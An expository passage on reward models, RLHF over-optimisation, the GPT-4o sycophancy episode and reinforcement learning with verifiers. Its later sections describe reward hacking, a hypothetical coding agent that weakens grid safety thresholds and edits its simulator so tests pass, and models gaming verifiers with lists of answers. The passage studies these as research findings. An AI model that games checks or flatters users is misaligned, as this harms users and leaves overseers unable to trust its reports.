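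The model is theoretical, with no measurements, and it assumes that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count. That is reasonable for someone who regrets staying up until three, but a person may also enjoy a silly video without being able to defend it. Behaviour alone can't show which self's preferences should count, just as it couldn't separate the raters' goals from their mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction starts to fall as sessions get longer, the feed probably relies heavily on impulse.

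### What YouTube and Facebook ask their users

YouTube described its own move in this direction on its company blog. When it began to use viewing time in its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change, but later concluded that people also regret some of what they watch. It now surveys viewers about individual videos to estimate "valued watchtime", the time they spend on videos they consider valuable.

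Critics doubt that this solves the problem. Arab News reported concerns that promoting the most satisfying videos could trap people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion. Milli and colleagues later found this drawback on a small scale. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. These criticisms could both be true of a score that combines surveys with viewing time, because its effect depends on how much weight each gets.

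Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar change to Facebook's short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, and its predictions move videos up or down in the ranking. When Meta's previous rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%.

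In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the ranking improved on the survey question whose answers it was trained to predict. They are weaker evidence that people were glad to have spent the time, because a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late.

Meta's researchers have compared this question with one that comes closer to considered preference. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected 58,000 to 77,000 answers to each of three questions in 18 countries. One was about interests, another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third was about how likely the user was to come back for similar posts. They judged each question by whether its answers helped predict who would return the next day.

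Without any survey answers, their model predicted this correctly for 78% of users. Adding answers to the question about coming back raised the figure to 83%, while adding answers to "worth your time" left it at 78%, so the researchers used the first question in the ranking. In a 14-day test, clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

This is a sensible way to find a survey question that predicts return visits, but a poor way to find out what users value. If people keep returning to things that weren't worth their time, the method will discard the survey question that would have revealed it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports Meta's approach, because in that model the user's considered self decides whether to visit. But the user returns just as surely after a visit worth 1 as after a visit worth 10. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their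 test was too short to establish long-term value.

### What surveys cost

Surveys produce far less data than clicks, and each question interrupts a user. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats the answers as scarce but high-quality data and uses them to correct a ranking that still learns mostly from behaviour. Meta does much the same, feeding its predictions of behaviour into the survey model. Such a model will struggle to distinguish videos a user loves from videos she regrets if she behaves identically towards both.

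People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer surveys. The other half are light users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 2% answer. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied, but among those who answer, the share is (5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4)/6, or 73%. Analysts can correct this by counting each light user's answer five times. Bakhshi and colleagues used a more elaborate version based on age, region and activity. Such weighting doesn't help if the annoyed users within each group are the ones who skip the question.

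Finally, people may give answers that make them look good. Someone who says she wants serious journalism and then watches celebrity gossip may lack self-control, or may never have wanted the journalism. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking people to choose posts for an imaginary user with given values, but the choices then reflect their idea of a good feed more than their own taste. Flattery can also distort the quick ratings that chat companies collect from users, who may reward answers that please them.

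### Changing real feeds

Several research groups have tested other rankings on people's actual feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, so results from one platform may not hold on another.

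A chronological feed is only one alternative to ranking by clicks. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either kept the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or replaced it with one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one also moved toxic posts down. The other three respectively added news from credible sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, and posts that a language model predicted both Republicans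 and Democrats would value.

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily drive users away. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect a platform could achieve more by changing its own ranking.

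Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably improve. All five alternatives used objectives that researchers had written for the good of society. A platform that ranked posts purely by its users' satisfaction might have rejected those alternatives.

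## Chat assistants: reward models trained on human ratings

A social media feed ranks existing posts, but a chat assistant has to write something new. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter wants one that is accurate, suits the job and sounds like her. As with the backflip, she would recognise a good one, but nobody could write a formula for it. A formula for cover letters also wouldn't work for other requests, such as explaining a bug.

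Developers first train language models on a written objective, minimising the log loss on the next word of text, mostly from the internet. This is a proper loss, and models learn a great deal from it, but they learn to continue documents. Given a question, such a model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Like the hospital score, it accurately predicts something other than what people need.

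For summaries, researchers also used ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote "The meeting moved to Tuesday." Under the simplest version of ROUGE, "The meeting never moved to Tuesday" gets a perfect score because it contains all five of those words, while "They will now meet a day later" gets zero because it shares none of them.

### What ratings achieved

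In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings instead, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train a language model. Raters preferred this model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers also picked the best of many summaries, using either ROUGE or the reward model to choose. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE.

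Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to instructions of all kinds in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and produced InstructGPT in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done for video clips.
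3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the result did not depend on the tastes of those who had. No hand-written reward function had produced anything comparable across such varied tasks. The same reward model had to score poems, summaries and advice, and it's hard to see how anyone could have written a function to do that.

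The third stage is also where most problems start. The model generates its own training examples, and they drift away from the answers that people rated. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this stage is not ordinary training with a different loss.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

To apply the usual penalty, developers need a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. They use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each answer, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the trained model than under the starting model, then average this over the trained model's answers. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, training maximises

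average reward − λ × KL(π from π₀)

where the developers choose λ. The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the policy with the highest value for each prompt:

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/λ)

where r(z) is the learned reward of answer z. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 3 and 2. With λ = 1, the better-scoring answer ends up with a probability of 73%, and the KL is 0.11. With λ = 0.25, its probability is 98% and the KL is 0.60. A small λ therefore means heavy optimisation.

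In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model, a method they called *direct preference optimisation*. Solving the formula for the reward gives λ ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

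P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))])).

The objective is still learned, but the language model's own probabilities express it. Developers can then adjust the model itself until this objective fits people's comparisons.

### Over-optimisation with an artificial gold standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how hard a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. This would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they used a program in place of the raters.

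"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The paper used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. It kept 10% of the labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. It then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

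They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without the KL penalty in most runs. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged but still changes which answers come out, and the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL and found that the gold score followed

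R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where zero is the starting model's average score. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at α/β. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Distance d | Samples n | True score |
|---|---|---|
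| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

At a distance of 4, the developer generates 24 million answers and picks one that is no better than a random answer from the starting model. The reward model's score, the only one a developer would normally see, keeps rising throughout.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at a distance of about 20 and return to zero at about 55. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because the real coefficients differ between the two methods and reinforcement learning covers distance much faster. At equal reward-model scores, the two methods looked fairly similar. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

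Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This test matters because they found their formulas by trial and error, which would normally be a reason to doubt them.

### Why the curve bends

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If the model scores an answer 2 points above the mean, the answer's expected true score is 1 point above the mean. Only half the apparent improvement is real, but selecting more strongly for high scores still improves the answers on average.

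Gao and colleagues instead blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the raters saw. OpenAI had observed this in other InstructGPT experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

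Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but collecting four times as many did. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

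The KL penalty let the model reach a higher score on the reward model at a given distance from the initial model, but it did not improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings.

Fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer retrains the reward model k times along the way, the formula implies that the final gold score rises by βd ln k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the last. Gao and colleagues derived this from assumptions about how the rounds add up and did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

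The study's main weakness is its gold standard. Real raters get tired, miss errors and like being flattered, while the gold model's labels are perfectly consistent and correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Labels can also differ from what people want, as when raters rewarded the robot hand for only appearing to grasp an object.

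### What later researchers confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the problem as picking the best of many answers whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL of at most K, they prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

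σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the logarithm is 7.6, so allowing a KL above 7.6 can't raise the limit and invites over-optimisation. A million comparisons would raise the logarithm to 12.2. A hundred times as much data therefore lifts the limit only from 3.9σ to 4.9σ.

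To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain.

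The experiment also confounds the number of comparisons with the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety. Their gold standard is still a model, and they list human preferences and real policy training as future work.

Not every flawed reward model makes the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, so that all its scores are wrong but it still ranks the answers perfectly. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true score rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

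Some errors do little harm even when they change the ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that training generally moves away from answers that score below the chat model's initial average. If that average is 5, a mediocre answer that gets 1 point instead of 3 would have become rarer anyway. Underrating an answer does more harm when the answer is among the best, because the chat model then never learns to give it. A developer should therefore worry most about answers that the reward model overrates.

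Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

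### An accurate reward model and a bad assistant

The reward model for the robot that folded its arm and spun was still 96.6% accurate on new comparisons. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem is general. A reward model can have low average error while the policy trained on it has high regret, which they call *error-regret mismatch*.

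They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic sets of test data for which regret can still be high.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of an assistant's answers are ordinary and worth 5 points, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other answer cites an invented source and is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is only 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will always invent sources. If the average error were below 0.005, the reward model could not score the bad answers above the good ones. If only one answer in a million were bad, the error would have to be below 0.000005 to guarantee this, and no test of ordinary size would detect the difference.

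Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with penalties like the one on KL. In this example, 1.2% of answers contain invented sources when λ = 2, but 13% do when λ = 1 and 96% do when λ = 0.5. The right λ depends on how rare the bad answers are and how much the reward model overrates them. The developer can't determine either from the average error.

Gans gives a similar example with three possible answers. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a feature that raters happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

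| Answer | Probability at the start | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, the learned reward looks useful because it ranks A above B and is rarely applied to C. Average acceptability starts at 0.743 and falls to 0.4 as λ approaches zero, where the model gives only answer C. Gans reports only these two endpoints, but applying his formula to the values of λ in between gives the whole over-optimisation curve.

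| λ | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training on this flawed reward produces better answers than no training. But as λ falls from 0.04 to 0.005, the learned reward improves by less than 3% while the answers get much worse.

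### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, ChatGPT users encountered over-optimisation of this general kind. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the company, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

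The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

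OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 3.0 and a flattering one 2.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If both signals have a weight of 1, the honest answer scores higher, with 3.5 against 3.4. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 2, the flattering answer scores higher, with 4.2 against 4.0. Both signals are learned from people, but an engineer sets the weight, much as X's engineers set the weight on replies.

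The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial was a weak independent check because it measured roughly what the new signal had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluation and trial results, which it later called the wrong decision.

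OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems of behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its other measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. These steps add checks outside the reward, but people often rate flattery highly, so training on their ratings still pushes the model towards it.

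### What a reward model learns when raters disagree

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, and some presumably came from real differences of opinion. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score and treats both kinds of disagreement as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that that single score follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and each pair comes up equally often.

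| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, so the assistant will give B, although a majority prefers A to B. If the developers had left C, which nobody considers best, out of the comparisons, A would have scored highest and the assistant would give A instead.

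That may be a good outcome, because B is nobody's last choice and a developer might want an assistant that avoids answers 40% of people dislike most. But the developer didn't choose this rule and may not know that the training method applies it. The rule also doesn't measure how much people care, since a rater who finds an answer slightly annoying and one who finds it dangerous each cast one vote.

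Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range shows that people disagree or that the raters were judging by different criteria. The developer can then choose a cautious policy that avoids answers whose range extends to low scores. When they applied this method to data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the model became less likely to prefer harmful answers when prompts were designed to get around its safeguards. The method can't determine whose view should win, so people still have to decide that.

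Gans suggests leaving part of that decision until someone uses the model. He proves that if everyone wants the same thing and the learned reward is right, training on it at any strength improves the average answer. If people weigh brevity, caution and detail differently, training heavily on one set of priorities makes the model worse for everyone else. A developer could instead keep a more general model, generate several answers and pick the one that best fits the user's priorities. This extends the advice for the X-ray classifier, which was to learn probabilities first and apply costs afterwards.

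His comparison assumes that the developer knows each user's weights and always finds the best answer for them. Real developers pay for every sample and select with an imperfect reward model. Gao and colleagues showed that best-of-n selection can over-optimise such a model too, so selecting afterwards helps with differences between people but doesn't correct errors in the score.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

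OpenAI could undo its mistake in days because the harm was visible and the old model was still available. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that if an agent is much better at getting what its reward specifies, optimising almost any fixed objective ends in catastrophe, whether designers wrote the objective or learned it from ratings.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this, because nobody would accept its changes. Designers can fix this loophole once they know about it, but Marklund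 and colleagues think there are too many such loopholes to list in advance.

Their main theorem puts a number on "too many". They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies between two baselines, the result of acting at random and the much worse result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above the threshold, the reward function must contain at least

(1/p) × D

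bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal is worth about 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the reward function needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, with perhaps terabytes needed to specify each safe outcome for the coding agent and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. These figures are rough illustrations.

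The theorem assumes that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reached them. It also assumes that the agent then finds the best possible policy for that reward. The most important assumption is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no evidence about whether the next one is.

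That last assumption is plainly false of people, as Marklund and colleagues recognise. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same value, and argue that this needn't reduce the information required if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The amount required therefore depends on how broad the groups are. If "the lights stay on" were one group that a capable agent could nearly always reach, p would be close to 1 and hardly any information would be needed. If safety depends on thousands of unrelated details, the requirement stays large. The theorem can't show which of these cases describes the real world.

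The danger seems remote for a chat assistant that writes one answer at a time, since a rater judges the answer itself and the model has little control over what follows. It's more relevant to agents that work for days with access to real systems. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their result applies to models that have finished training, because these no longer explicitly optimise anything.

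They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designers can supply, some reward function with some limited amount of optimisation will do better than acting at random. They limit optimisation with a KL penalty, the same kind that developers use for chat assistants. As an alternative, they recommend studying systems that keep learning what people want while the agent works, as Christiano and colleagues did with Pong, so that the objective is never fixed.

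## Mathematics and code: rewards computed by a checking program

A reward model trained on ratings becomes unreliable once the language model's answers differ greatly from the ones people rated. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid using a reward model. A competition problem has a known answer, and code either passes or fails its tests, so a program can check each attempt and assign the reward. Researchers call such a program a *verifier* and the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

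Computing rewards with a checking program is a return to written objectives. The designers supply reference answers or tests, and rules for comparing the model's output with them. They don't have to describe good reasoning, because training searches for it by trial and error.

### From sixteen attempts to one update

Suppose a competition problem has the answer 210. The model writes sixteen solutions, each with its working and a boxed final answer. The verifier checks only whether the boxed answer is 210, and gives 1 point if it is and 0 if it isn't. Say four of the sixteen match.

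The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an attempt with reward r has an *advantage* of

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the words of the four correct solutions more likely and those of the other twelve less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

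If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all sixteen had been right or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The checking program assigns one reward to the whole solution, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one. Training then makes both kinds of solution more likely.

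### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known account of this kind of training is DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a language model that had only learned to continue text, and was not first trained to imitate good answers. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for putting its working between the right tags. The training problems included 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming competitions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

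DeepSeek said it used no learned reward model for these reasoning tasks because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. With a rule-based reward, it was willing to optimise very hard. Training ran for 10,400 updates with only a tiny KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how much it changed overall.

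During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The reward didn't depend on length or on checking one's work, so the model presumably picked up both because they led to more right answers. The mathematics training problems came from competitions held before 2023, so the test was largely independent of them, though DeepSeek acknowledges that its filter for leaked test questions could miss paraphrases.

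R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward penalized neither problem. DeepSeek first trained the next model, R1, to imitate some readable solutions, then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can follow.

DeepSeek did use learned reward models to train R1 for writing and conversation. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of human raters, and a safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model being trained got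 worse at competitive programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (general answers) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

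R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at competition mathematics, but far worse at tasks its verifier couldn't check. R1's gain on ArenaHard is less impressive than it looks, because a language model judges the answers and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's own prompt to collect the comparisons for its helpfulness model. User votes on Chatbot Arena are better evidence, and R1 tied for first place there a week after its release, in a ranking adjusted for style.

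### Rewards from experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader case for such rewards in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that an agent's reward should come from what happens in its environment instead of from a person's judgement in advance. Someone rating an untried plan may mark down a good idea because it is unfamiliar. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* gives the example of a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep has improved. It agrees that systems need such signals, but objects that an account centred on reward leaves out one of the main ways people learn, which is from each other through language.

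AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that powerful future systems will have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with today's language models. But he reads Silver and Sutton as claiming that people know, at least in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people's welfare, and he strongly disagrees.

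The health agent example supports Byrnes's point. Hours of sleep are a measurable outcome but still a proxy for health. An agent could raise them by recommending sedatives or persuading the user to give up evenings with friends. Basing the reward on real outcomes prevents some errors of human judgement, but somebody still has to choose the outcomes and decide how much each counts.

Byrnes was less worried about the reasoning models of the time. OpenAI's o3 had a reputation for dishonesty, but Byrnes expected companies to correct this soon with ordinary methods, since a signal that penalizes flagrant lying and cheating is as easy to obtain as one that rewards right answers. That may be true of flagrant cheating, but a verifier can't penalize cheating it doesn't detect.

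### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that verifiers with hand-written matching rules often reject correct answers written in an equivalent form, such as the same quantity in different units. Verifiers can also accept wrong answers, which is common in programming because a few tests can't cover every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which at least a quarter of the audited tasks accepted a wrong solution.

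How much a verifier's errors matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose the verifier flips each mark with probability ε. A correct answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the difference is 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.15, correct answers still earn 0.7 points more, and the errors average out over many attempts. Plesner and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang cites, found that random error rates of up to 15% did little harm to training.

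But a weak set of tests gives the same wrong program a full point on every attempt, just as it would a correct one, so more training doesn't average the error out. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), which Zhang also describes, the effects of systematic false acceptances ranged from a lower final score to complete collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict how severe they would be.

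Zhang tested the effect of naturally occurring errors, using 250 short Python exercises from a public collection called MBPP. MBPP has about 3 tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained the same small model on the same exercises in five runs rewarded with the original tests and five rewarded with the extended tests. Each run had 400 updates, and Zhang registered the main predictions beforehand.

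The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected, and judged that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the other disagreements came from problems with the tests. On new exercises, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.2 percentage points better, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same kinds of errors.

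So in this experiment, a verifier that accepted some incorrect programs did little harm. Zhang found the same pattern in two other models, but all three were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the training was short. The exercises also offered no general trick to learn, because an incorrect program that passes the tests for one exercise is usually no use on the next.

Zhang could also predict which exercises would produce errors. Before training, the model wrote sixteen solutions to each exercise, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with the amount of reward wrongly given during training. A developer could use the count to decide which exercises need better tests.

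### A trick that works on every problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that does have a general trick. A model reads descriptions of several trains, some heading east and others west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks that the rule gives the right direction for each train. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it is useless for any other train.

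Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, because only a real rule still works after the renaming. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed only the first check.

| Model | Answers that passed only the first check |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
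| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
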